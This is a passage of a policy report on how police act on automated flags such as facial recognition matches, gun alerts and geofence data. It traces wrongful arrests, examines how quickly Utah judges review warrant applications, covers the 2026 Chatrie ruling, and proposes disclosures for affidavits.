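The Metropolitan Police also tried fixed cameras in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026, with staff monitoring them remotely. Its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests. The force said there had been "just one false alert" among almost half a million faces. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that outsiders could not verify this because the force had not released its full evaluation.

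British Transport Police had less success at London railway stations, where they scanned more than 500,000 faces between February and July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The system produced one alert, and it was false. That rate of false alerts per face scanned is no worse than the Metropolitan Police's, which is about one in 300,000, but the Metropolitan Police's cameras also correctly picked out about 2,000 people on the watchlist. An officer at a railway station who had read that 99.5% of alerts are right would have trusted the alert there far too much.

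### Searches after the crime

A detective who follows up a retrospective search usually has time to look for other evidence. But Biometric Update reports that British inspectors found investigators did not always corroborate possible matches before acting. In the United States, a 2025 Washington Post review found that some police departments had arrested people on a face match without corroboration.

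A lack of training may explain some of the British cases. In a Home Office survey of 779 people who use the national police database, nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Less experienced investigators were also more likely to ask for a search. Only 13% of eligible users responded, so the results may not be typical.

Inspectors also found that police forces often lacked the information to judge how well their searches worked. Two forces each made more than 25,000 search requests in a year, while several made fewer than a thousand. Forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance. If a force does not know how many past matches were right, it cannot tell its detectives how far to trust new ones.

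The data protection regulator, the ICO, has audited several forces. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reports that it was "encouraged" by its findings in South Wales and Gwent in 2025. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that by August 2026 the ICO had made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. At the Metropolitan Police, the regulator found that officers did not get refresher training on live facial recognition and that the force kept no official record of who had completed the course. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that all three of the regulator's urgent recommendations concerned retrospective searches. These audits check training, records and responsibilities, so a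 force could do well in them without knowing how many wrong matches its operators accept.

The Metropolitan Police has since begun a six-month trial of handheld facial recognition with 100 trained officers, described in UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London*. An officer photographs someone, and the phone compares the picture with the force's custody photographs. The rules avoid two of the problems in Romford. The phone shows a possible match only if it clears a threshold, and an officer who wants to identify someone must first try other reasonable methods. The officer must then consider the match alongside any other information available. The officer is better placed to check a match than an operator in a van, because the officer can talk to the person and may already have a name or a document to compare with it.

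### Leads from American immigration tools

The London trials suggest judging other tools by whether an officer can easily find out that a flag is wrong and is free to act on that finding. The tools that American immigration officers use do badly by this standard, though the public evidence is testimony and allegations, with no counts like those from London.

The ICE officer in the Oregon case did not know what data lay behind ELITE's lead, so the officer could not have told whether an address came from last month's records or from a lease that ended years ago. Even if the scores were accurate, about 30 of every 100 addresses that scored 70 would be wrong, and other people may live there. Officers could watch the building or check recent records before they knock, but that takes hours.

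The problem with Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-matching app, is that officers may not accept documents as proof that a match is wrong. In London, an identity document or a fingerprint scan was enough to overturn a match, and police discovered all 14 errors this way. Congressman Bennie Thompson, a political opponent of the administration, claims that a Mobile Fortify match can outweigh even a birth certificate. His account does not show how often this has happened. But if it is accurate, the agency has given up the one check that reliably caught errors in London. An officer could then be unable to clear someone even with plenty of time and all the right documents.

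The US Border Patrol's alerts about driving patterns are harder to correct, even for an officer who wants to, because the trip did fit the pattern, as with the flagged airline bookings. The driver may offer an innocent reason, such as a night shift or a sick relative, but the officer can rarely confirm it at the roadside. Homeland Security teams that flag unusual financial activity have a similar problem because the payments usually did take place and only their purpose is in doubt, but they can ask for more records before anyone approaches the customer. An officer at the roadside can settle the doubt most quickly by searching the car, so checking the flag can intrude further on the driver.

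## Wrongful arrests traced step by step

Unlike an officer at the roadside, a detective with a face match can usually check it without going near the suspect, by phoning an employer or asking a bank for records. Court papers and news reports show what detectives did in several cases where police arrested an innocent person. Much of the detail comes from lawsuits by the people arrested, and the police dispute some of it.

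### Angela Lipps and the fake ID card

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to take money from several banks around Fargo, North Dakota, according to Carmenaty's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest* (2026). Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar theft, ran the photograph from a fake ID card through Clearview AI, a commercial face-search program. The program returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Elizabethton, Tennessee.

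West Fargo passed the result to Fargo, where detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance pictures of the woman in the banks. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted this in March 2026, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). A match to the card can at best show whose face is on it, and a thief can carry a card with someone else's face. Clearview could therefore have matched the photograph correctly and still led police to the wrong woman, a mistake that no validation study of the software would measure.

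Lipps's court-appointed lawyer, Jay Greenwood, gave a different account in Fox News' *Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother*, saying police had searched poor stills from badly placed security cameras. Zibolski's version is more likely, since it embarrassed his own department and matches Lipps's later lawsuit.

A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photo, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). According to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*, a detective wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match in facial features, body type and hairstyle. This comparison checked the same resemblance a second time, and the person making it already had a name in mind. Lipps's complaint says that her build, face and tattoos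 differed from those of the woman in the video, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

An investigator in West Fargo reviewed the same lead and did not seek a warrant, according to the lawsuit. The department said its detectives lacked enough evidence to charge anyone. Its policy allowed only specially trained officers to use the software and prohibited arrests based solely on a match. Fargo has acknowledged in court that it had no written policy or in-house training, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

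Both departments had the same match, but only Fargo sought charges. The comparison is imperfect because West Fargo's detectives were investigating a different theft and may have had weaker evidence, but it suggests that the wrong match alone was not enough to jail Lipps. Clearview says trained officers must corroborate its results, and that is the step that failed. This requirement was a weak safeguard because Fargo had no contract with any facial recognition vendor and got the match second-hand.

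Ordinary evidence contradicted the identification of Lipps. Bank records showed her depositing Social Security cheques and buying cigarettes and petrol near her home at the time of the thefts. No witness from the banks had identified her, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Police usually need a legal request to get bank records, but they could have phoned her. Nobody from Fargo contacted her before the arrest.

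### What the judge in North Dakota knew

On 30 June 2025, North Dakota charged Lipps with eight felonies, and a judge approved a nationwide arrest warrant. The lawsuit accuses Detective Lucas Heck, who requested the warrant, of failing to disclose that the match came from the card and was only a lead. Fargo denies that he misrepresented the result and says that investigators also used other methods. But if the detectives believed that West Fargo had searched the surveillance pictures, as Zibolski said, they could not have told the judge that the match came from the card.

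Zibolski's successor, Travis Stefonowicz, defended the arrest by telling Fox News that the warrant indicated that the state's attorney (the local prosecutor) and a judge had found probable cause. Both depended on what the police had told them, so their approval is poor evidence that the police had investigated properly.

US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent 163 days in custody, but the match may not have caused all of that time. According to the complaint, she stayed in a Tennessee jail for several months while authorities there resolved alleged probation violations in an unrelated case. Greenwood says she also fought extradition.

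Lipps first appeared in a North Dakota court on 31 October. Stefonowicz said the assigned detective did not learn that she was in the state until 5 December. Yet six Fargo detectives received an email about her arrest in July, according to Kramer's *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*. In the intervening months, none of them seems to have checked where she had been in the spring.

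The error came out because Greenwood asked for proof of where she had been. Her family sent the bank records, he forwarded them to the prosecutor, and the police interviewed her. She left jail on 24 December 2025. Zibolski said he learned about the card only in March 2026, after local television reported the case.

Lipps has still not been formally exonerated. The prosecutor can refile the charges, and her lawyer told Ratanpal, for *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026), that the police had refused to state that she was not involved. She is suing for $10 million in damages. By December 2026 Fargo had asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

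The day after Zibolski's press conference, the Fargo Police Department issued its first policy on facial recognition, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026). Detectives should now submit every picture of an incident, and may no longer use searches by other police departments. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor must confirm that independent evidence supports the match. The officer must also record other steps taken to confirm the identity, such as interviews, bank records or a "review of open social media accounts". The detective in the Lipps case had looked at Lipps's social media accounts. If supervisors accept a comparison of photographs as such a review, they could approve the same mistake. The policy also does not require officers to mention the search in the affidavit.

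### Robert Williams and the Detroit line-up

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over the theft of watches from a Shinola shop. A search had matched a grainy surveillance picture to his driving licence photograph, as WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement* recounts. Police had then shown a witness Williams's picture among pictures of other people, known as fillers, and this photo line-up appeared to confirm the match.

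The witness's choice, like the shop assistant's in the earlier example, was not independent of the match. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, said in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that police who hold such line-ups have "used a computer to create a rigged lineup."

A line-up identification is much weaker evidence when software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time, and picks an innocent suspect 10% of the time if he looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do. An identification then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. In the earlier worked example, it would raise the chance of guilt to 73%, from the 31% that remained after the investigator's review. Now suppose the software chose an innocent man for his resemblance, and the witness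 picks him 50% of the time. An identification then multiplies the odds by only 1.2 and raises the chance to 35%, though the witness may be just as confident.

The magistrate could have asked how the suspect came to be in the line-up, but only if the warrant application gave some reason to ask. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* says Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by omitting information from the application. The prosecutor later dismissed the case. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes officers admitting that "the computer got it wrong".

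Police relied on line-ups in all the known wrongful arrests from facial recognition in Detroit, according to ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. In one of these cases, they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023. She was eight months pregnant, but the woman who took part in the crime was not visibly pregnant.

The city settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a match, or because of a line-up that directly follows one, and they may not hold a line-up based solely on a match. The examiners who run the searches must tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that makes a result less reliable, which gives a judge more information than most of the laws discussed earlier. MIRS News' *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* adds that Williams received $300,000, that the city agreed to an audit of every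 case since 2017 in which officers used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant, and that a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

These rules address how Detroit's errors reached a judge. In Fargo, a detective personally compared the pictures instead of holding a line-up. A department could still treat that comparison as additional evidence, and "sole basis" laws have the same weakness.

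### How a match turned into a "recognised" suspect

The case of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, shows how easily the origin of a facial recognition match can be lost. The ACLU publicised the case in 2026, and Yu and Wessler describe it in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties. The bank's investigator sent a security picture to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a facial recognition search and replied with Williams's name and photograph.

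The investigator told police in Montgomery County that the name came from "facial recognition software", but not who had run the search or how. The investigator gave the other two counties even less information, writing that the suspect had been "recognized" as Kimberlee Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County case. To a detective, it would seem that a person had recognised her and that another police force suspected her, when both the identification and the suspicion came from a single search by a stranger.

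Detectives compared the photographs and thought she looked similar. They did not check whether she had been in Maryland, although location-tagged social media posts placed her in Oklahoma. They also did not follow up the name on a fraudulent cheque. The ACLU, which represents her, says the police concealed the search from the court when they applied for a warrant. Guards at a military base found the outstanding warrants during an identity check in June 2021, when she was accompanying her daughter on a food delivery. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

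Sometimes a detective looks for other evidence and finds that it contradicts the match. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, suspected Robert Dillon over an incident at a McDonald's. Dillon lived in Fort Myers, on the other side of the state. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) says that police searched a plate-reader database, which indicated that his vehicles had not been in the county on the days around the incident. The officer allegedly knew this when he swore the affidavit but left it out, along with the poor quality of the picture and Dillon's denial. If this is true, the judge saw the match from one automated tool but not the results from another that cast doubt on it.

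Yu and Wessler mention two other wrongful arrests. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

A correct review can also fail if the result does not reach the people who act. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert, a program that looks for guns in pictures from about 7,000 school cameras, flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was holding a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

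| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three reviewers examine the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The Baltimore Banner published the same times but got them from the school system, so its report does not independently confirm them. According to WJBC, the principal said the security department had cancelled the alert before anyone called the police. The order of events is therefore fairly certain, though the exact times depend on the official account.

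The reviewers took at most two minutes to reach the right answer, and one of them worked for the county police. But Omnilert also sent alerts and cancellations to the school's own staff, supposedly only to keep them informed. The official statement does not explain why the principal reported an alert that the reviewers had cancelled 11 minutes earlier. It reached officers as a report of a person with a weapon, and they pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him.

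As in the Romford trial, someone outside the review could act on a flag that the reviewers had rejected. Baltimore County promised more training for principals and reminders for school police officers. Withholding alerts from school staff until the reviewers approve them would be more reliable, though it would delay a warning about a real gun by a minute or two.

### Which conditions failed

| Person | Condition that failed | How it failed |
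|---|---|---|
| Angela Lipps | Information, independence | Detectives misunderstood which picture West Fargo had searched, then compared faces again |
| Robert Williams | Independence, information | The line-up repeated the match, and the application allegedly misled the magistrate |
| Kimberlee Williams | Information, independence | Messages obscured the source of the match, and detectives only compared photographs |
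| Robert Dillon | Information | The affidavit allegedly left out evidence against the match |
| Taki Allen | Authority | Reviewers cancelled the alert, but the principal could still pass it to police |

Lack of time does not appear in the table. Heavy caseloads may have discouraged detectives from checking, but none of them had to decide within seconds, as officers beside a live camera do. Catching these errors did not require understanding a neural network. In Lipps's case, a judge could have asked which picture the police had searched and what placed her in North Dakota. The detective might have had to go back to West Fargo to answer the first question, and the second should have exposed the lack of evidence.

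### At least 16 known cases

Yu and Wessler list 14 people whom American police wrongfully arrested between February 2019 and August 2025 because of a false facial recognition match. At least seven of the arrests followed a contaminated line-up. The most recent count, by Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group at New York University's law school, is at least 16. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reported her figure in September 2026 without listing the cases, so Yu and Wessler's lower count for the ACLU is easier to check.

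Even a careful count of wrongful arrests depends on what the police disclose. In 2021, police in Minnesota detained Kylese Perryman, then 19, for five days over a carjacking and robberies. Work records and phone data supported his claim that he was elsewhere. Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023) reports that officials first blamed facial recognition, then said the pictures had been too unclear for it. His lawyers could not establish whether a program or a person had made the mistake, and he is not on the ACLU's list.

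Some errors never reach the public record. Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger in 2023 because of a casino's face match. His driving licence was genuine, but the arresting officer suggested that an accomplice at the state licensing office might explain it. A prosecutor could not confirm Killinger's identity and referred the case to a detective, Monique Sheahan, who concluded that police had the wrong man. Her superiors ordered her not to write a report saying so, according to court records reported in Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. The prosecutor and Sheahan had both reviewed the match properly, but outsiders would probably not have learned of the error without the lawsuit over the arrest. Kimberlee Williams's case took about five years to become public, so more wrongful arrests from 2024 and 2025 may still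 emerge.

The known cases also don't show how often investigators reject wrong matches, because a rejected match doesn't produce an arrest or a lawsuit. West Fargo's decision became known only because Fargo made the opposite one. The NYPD's main unit ran about 26,000 analyses in 2025, and the ACLU lists one wrongful arrest in New York that year. These figures don't give an error rate, because many searches lead to no arrest and an unknown number of mistakes stay hidden. The audit Detroit agreed to could be more informative, since it covers warrants that held up as well as those that did not.

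The hardest question is whether these arrests go wrong more often than others. Witnesses and detectives also pick out innocent people without software, and Perryman may have been one of them. A fair comparison would measure how often prosecutors drop charges because police arrested the wrong person, in cases that began with a match and in similar cases that did not. Fargo's new policy calls for a monthly review of searches and case outcomes, which could provide the data for cases that began with a match. The department would also have to collect outcomes for its other arrests.

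## How judges review warrant applications

Police in Utah apply for search warrants through an online system called e-Warrants, which logs to the second when an officer submits an affidavit, when a judge opens it and when the judge decides. These logs are better evidence of how judges handle ordinary applications than wrongful arrests, which are a poor guide because they become public mainly through lawsuits and press reports. Researchers in law and linguistics used the logs for *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), which they describe as the largest quantitative study of warrants of any kind.

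### Three minutes in Utah

The study covers 33,465 applications, including resubmissions, from March 2017 to January 2020. More than 3,200 officers wrote them and nearly 120 judges and magistrates reviewed them. The applications range from requests for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers to requests for night-time raids. The study does not separate those that relied on automated flags from the rest.

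Judges approved over 93% of warrant applications on first submission and eventually approved 98%, after officers revised and resubmitted some of the others. These figures exclude applications that officers withdrew. Including them lowers the rates to about 90% and 97%.

The median review took three minutes, and judges finished about one in ten within sixty seconds. The table gives times in minutes and seconds. The means leave out 17 reviews that apparently lasted more than 60 hours.

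| Outcome | Reviews | Median time | Mean time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

Judges took more than twice as long to deny warrant applications as to approve them. In theory, denials should be faster, because a judge can stop reading as soon as one legal requirement is missing but has to check them all before approving. The researchers infer that judges start out expecting to approve an application, and approve it quickly if everything looks normal.

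The median approved affidavit had 979 words, which would take about four minutes to read at the average adult speed of 238 words a minute. Three minutes might be enough for a shorter, simpler document. Judges know the format and probably read faster, so the researchers tried speeds of up to 650 words a minute. Even at that speed, many reviews were too short for the judge to have read the whole document. The researchers concluded that judges skimmed at least half of the approved applications or did not read them in full.

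Judges can harmlessly skim some parts of an affidavit, such as the standard wording and the passage about the officer's career, known as the "hero statement". The researchers used a language model to pick out the factual allegations, which had a median length of 465 words, or about two minutes' reading at average speed. A typical review therefore left the judge time to read the facts once, with less than a minute to think about them and issue the warrant.

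More worryingly, judges spent hardly any more time on long affidavits than on short ones. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was no higher when the researchers counted only the factual allegations. After they adjusted for differences between judges, districts and types of crime, every 600 extra words was associated with about one more minute of review. That is still more than twice the average reading speed.

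Judges and academics who saw early results suggested that easy cases explained the fast approvals. De Figueiredo and colleagues tested this by removing several kinds of application from the data. Without drunk-driving cases, the median approval time rose from 2:50 to 3:11. Without resubmissions it rose by three seconds, and without near-duplicates it fell slightly.

They also looked at 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, leaving out drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. The affidavits were about as long as usual. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time, no-knock search that the officer had justified in nearly 2,700 words. The judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it in that time.

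Finally, the researchers read 231 randomly chosen approvals. Roughly as they had expected, most were justified and a few were not. In one of the weaker cases, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and wanted DNA samples from two suspects, but did not explain in the affidavit what the DNA would prove. In a separate sample of very fast approvals, a judge had taken 39 seconds to authorise the seizure of "a rose gold iPhone" without naming its owner. The mistake was probably harmless, but the warrant's wording would have allowed police to take anyone's rose gold iPhone.

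### The Utah judiciary's objections

Utah's judiciary disputes the study. In a statement reported in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said it had pointed out inaccurate data and problems with the methods almost a year before publication, and that the researchers chose not to make its suggested corrections. According to the judiciary's own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

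The two sides' figures may not conflict. If a judge opens an application and leaves it on the screen for hours, the mean rises but the median barely changes. The study's own mean was about nine minutes without the 17 extreme cases and almost 23 minutes with them, so an average of 12 minutes and a median of three could both be correct. The median is more informative here, because a long review of one application does not protect the people named in the others.

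The complaint about inaccurate data is harder to assess because the statement did not identify the errors. Some judges had told the researchers about a glitch that logged them out halfway through a review, which is one possible source of error. If the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded times would be too short. The researchers found no evidence of this but acknowledged that their version of the data might not have shown it. But a faulty clock would not change the approval rates or explain the warrant for the iPhone.

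### What a high approval rate can mean

An innocent explanation for the 98% approval rate is that police rarely submit weak applications. Officers want approval and learn what judges require. Prosecutors in some Utah districts check drafts. Detectives also drop some leads without taking them to a judge, as West Fargo's did with Angela Lipps. Police may prepare better applications because they know a judge will review them, in which case review prevents some bad searches that never appear in the statistics.

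The approval rate cannot show whether this explanation is right. Suppose judges refuse 20 out of 1,000 applications. They made no mistakes if those were the only unsound ones, but they missed at least 80 if 100 were unsound. The researchers could not tell which case was closer to the truth, partly because the state had not kept the text of refused applications.

Careful preparation by the police would explain the high approval rate and some of the speed, but not why review times were so weakly related to length, why judges approved documents with obvious defects, or why judges differed from one another. Within a single district, some judges approved nearly everything while others approved less than 80%, and the slowest took nine or ten times as long as the fastest.

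The judges reviewed warrant applications in shifts, so they did not all see the same ones. Police officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If these were mostly weak applications, lenient judges received more of them, and the judges differ in strictness more than their approval rates suggest. The tactic is also evidence that some judges do act as a check on police, since officers would have no reason to avoid a judge who approved everything.

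Mistakes are hard to correct later. In an older study of 7,500 cases in nine counties, which de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, defendants asked the court to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. Judges also seldom learn whether the searches they approved found anything, so a judge who regularly approves fruitless searches may never find out.

### An older study and a British alternative

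Judges reviewed warrant applications quickly even before electronic warrants. In a study published in 1985, Richard Van Duizend and colleagues observed 84 American warrant proceedings, which lasted a median of two minutes and 12 seconds. The officer and the judge were usually in the same room, so the convenience of approving warrants on a screen cannot fully explain Utah's figures.

Britain gives some of its reviewing judges technical support. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, police and intelligence agencies that want to intercept messages or hack a device normally need approval from a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge. The commissioner reviews a decision that a minister or a senior police officer has already made. The Act also created a Technology Advisory Panel, which advises the chief commissioner and ministers on how new technology affects these powers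 and how agencies can use them while intruding less on privacy.

This system is stronger than Utah's on competence. It also encourages care, because a commissioner who refuses a warrant must give written reasons. But the commissioner checks whether the earlier decision was lawful and reasonable, and does not investigate the facts afresh. The Act also does not require the panel to examine individual applications. The commissioners refuse few warrants and, as in Utah, it is unclear how many they should have refused.

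The commissioners also do not handle most of the flags discussed so far. Police in England who wanted to search a burglary suspect's home after a face match would normally apply to a magistrate, who has no technology panel to consult.

### When the affidavit leaves out the software

Time and expert advice do not help a judge with facts that the officer leaves out. Parallel construction, which hides how police found a suspect, does not require a lie. If a witness picks a man out of a line-up after software has matched his face, the affidavit can truthfully state that a witness identified him. A judge who does not know about the software match will give the identification too much weight.

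The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police often obscured their use of facial recognition. Some police reports said officers had identified a suspect "through investigative means", and others credited a witness or a police officer. The ACLU makes a similar allegation about the Maryland warrant for Kimberlee Williams.

Officers may have been trained to think this way. The Chicago police slide quoted earlier included an instruction not to let software "become exculpatory evidence", meaning evidence that helps to clear a suspect. American prosecutors must disclose such evidence to the defence. The instruction might be innocent advice to find better evidence, so that a case does not fail when a lawyer challenges the software. It could also encourage officers to leave a low similarity score or a list of other plausible candidates out of a warrant application, both of which the judge needs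 to know about.

In the United States, a defendant can challenge a warrant under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) if the officer deliberately or recklessly included a false statement in the application and the warrant depended on it. Lower courts have applied the same principle to omissions. But the defendant has to make a substantial case before the court will hold a hearing, which is difficult for someone who does not know that police used the software.

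### Police reports written by software

A language model's mistakes can also mislead a judge without the officer intending it. If a program drafts a report from body-camera audio, and the officer signs it and later copies the facts into an affidavit, any mistakes the model made in those facts become part of a sworn statement.

In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, wrote about an immigration agent's use of ChatGPT in a footnote to an opinion on agents' use of force. Body-camera video showed the agent giving ChatGPT a brief description and some images and asking it to write the narrative for a report. Ellis wrote that this undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". She could see that the reports were inaccurate because she had video to compare them with, whereas a judge deciding on a warrant usually has only the officer's text.

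Two states have passed laws on police reports written with AI. Utah's 2025 law requires a report that contains AI-generated text to include a notice saying so, and the officer must certify that they have checked the report for accuracy. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires the report to name the program. Police there must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, and record who used the program and which footage it drew on.

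California's rule is more useful to a court because it preserves evidence of the officer's review. A lawyer can compare the two versions and ask why the officer left an error in place. Utah's certificate shows only that the officer claims to have checked. Both laws apply to police reports, so a judge who sees only an affidavit based on such a report may never see the notice.

Language models make it easy to write long, fluent affidavits, but Utah's judges spent little extra time on long ones. If officers start submitting twice as much text, judges may skip more of it.

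### A geofence warrant, step by step

Most warrants concern a suspect or a place that police have already linked to a crime. With a geofence warrant, police choose an area and a period of time, and a company lists the phones that were there. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes one such case, in which a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, on 20 May 2019. Security footage appeared to show him talking on a phone beforehand, but police could not identify him. On 14 June they asked a magistrate for a warrant for data from Google, which stored the movements of people who used its Location History service.

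| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Police ask for permission to carry out all three steps | Magistrate |
| Step 1 | Google supplies anonymised locations for phones within 150 metres of the credit union, from 30 minutes before the robbery to 30 minutes after | Nobody makes a new decision |
| Step 2 | Google supplies two hours of anonymised movements, inside and outside the area, for a shorter list of phones | Police choose the phones |
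| Step 3 | Google supplies names and phone numbers for a still shorter list | Police choose the people |

The magistrate made one decision, before anyone knew how many phones the search would find. Jacobs reports in *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant* that Google's first list contained 19 users and that police eventually obtained the identities of three. If the robber was among the 19 and there was no other evidence, each user had about a 5% chance of being him. Among the last three, the average chance was 33%. Most of the suspicion against any individual therefore arose while officers narrowed the list, and no judge reviewed their choices.

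One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area straight afterwards. A magistrate who reviewed the case again before step 3 could have asked how the other two phones had moved and whether police needed all three names. A second review would have taken little time compared with the 25 days between the robbery and the application.

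The search seems to have led to the right man. Officers found demand notes and nearly $100,000 in Chatrie's home and say he confessed, according to *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* (Fritze, 2026). But police also learned the names of two other people because of where their phones had been.

Chatrie asked the courts to exclude the location data. The trial judge concluded that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. Under this good-faith exception, a magistrate's approval can make evidence usable even if the magistrate should have refused the warrant. A panel of the federal appeals court then ruled that police had not conducted a search, because Chatrie had voluntarily shared his location with Google. The full appeals court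 split evenly.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the data was a search. Location History recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that people reasonably expect their phone's location to stay private, even if a company stores the records and police look at only a short period. Four justices joined her opinion in full. Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but treated the data as Chatrie's property, as Reason's *In Big Win for Fourth Amendment Advocates* (2026) explains.

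The court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the lower courts. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito complained that "not one iota" of the majority opinion would affect the outcome for Chatrie. Police1's *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment* advises investigators that they must now show probable cause, define the search narrowly, and collect as little information as possible about uninvolved people. The ruling therefore involves a judge at the start, but leaves open whether police must return to the judge before they identify anyone.

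*Chatrie* may have limited practical effect on searches of Google's location data. Google received more than 11,000 geofence requests in 2020, but it now stores more location data on users' own phones, where a request to the company cannot reach it. The ruling could matter more for other tools, such as networks of cameras and plate readers. Law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson told Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*, that *Chatrie* "plants the seeds" for arguments that other mass surveillance might also need a warrant.

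### What police should tell the judge

A warrant requirement helps only if the application gives the judge enough information to evaluate the flag. Judges differ on how likely guilt or the presence of evidence must be to satisfy probable cause. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1982 survey of 166 judges whose answers ranged from 10% to 90% and averaged about 45%. In a 2016 survey of 124 judges, the average was just under 50%.

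In the earlier worked example, a candidate had a 31% chance of being the culprit after the investigator's review and an 81% chance after a second, independent review. Both survey averages fall between these figures, well below 81%. An affidavit that says only "facial recognition software identified the suspect" could describe either case. To tell them apart, the judge needs to know which tool police used and how often it is wrong.

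If police object that disclosure would reveal their methods to criminals, that is a reason to delay publication, but not to withhold information from the judge. Utah already seals search warrant documents for 20 days by default, and officers can ask for longer.

A better objection is that judges who skim affidavits will skim the error rates too. The information therefore has to be short and easy to find. Utah's officers already choose from templates for particular types of warrant, such as those for drunk-driving blood tests, GPS tracking and drones. The state could add a few questions for automated tools:

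- Which tool did police use, and on what picture or data?
- How many people or records did it search, and how many other candidates did it return?
- How often was it wrong in independent tests under similar conditions?
- What evidence did police obtain independently of the flag?
- What evidence points away from the suspect?

If nobody has tested the tool, the officer should have to tell the judge, who would then know to rely on the other evidence. If the tool searches a large database, the form should also state how many wrong matches to expect. A judge, especially one with little scientific training, is less likely to misunderstand "about ten innocent people" than "one in a million".

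These questions could prevent mistakes before the judge reads the answers. In the Lipps case, having to name the picture might have exposed the error. A false answer would also be easier to challenge under *Franks* than a vague account that omits the software.

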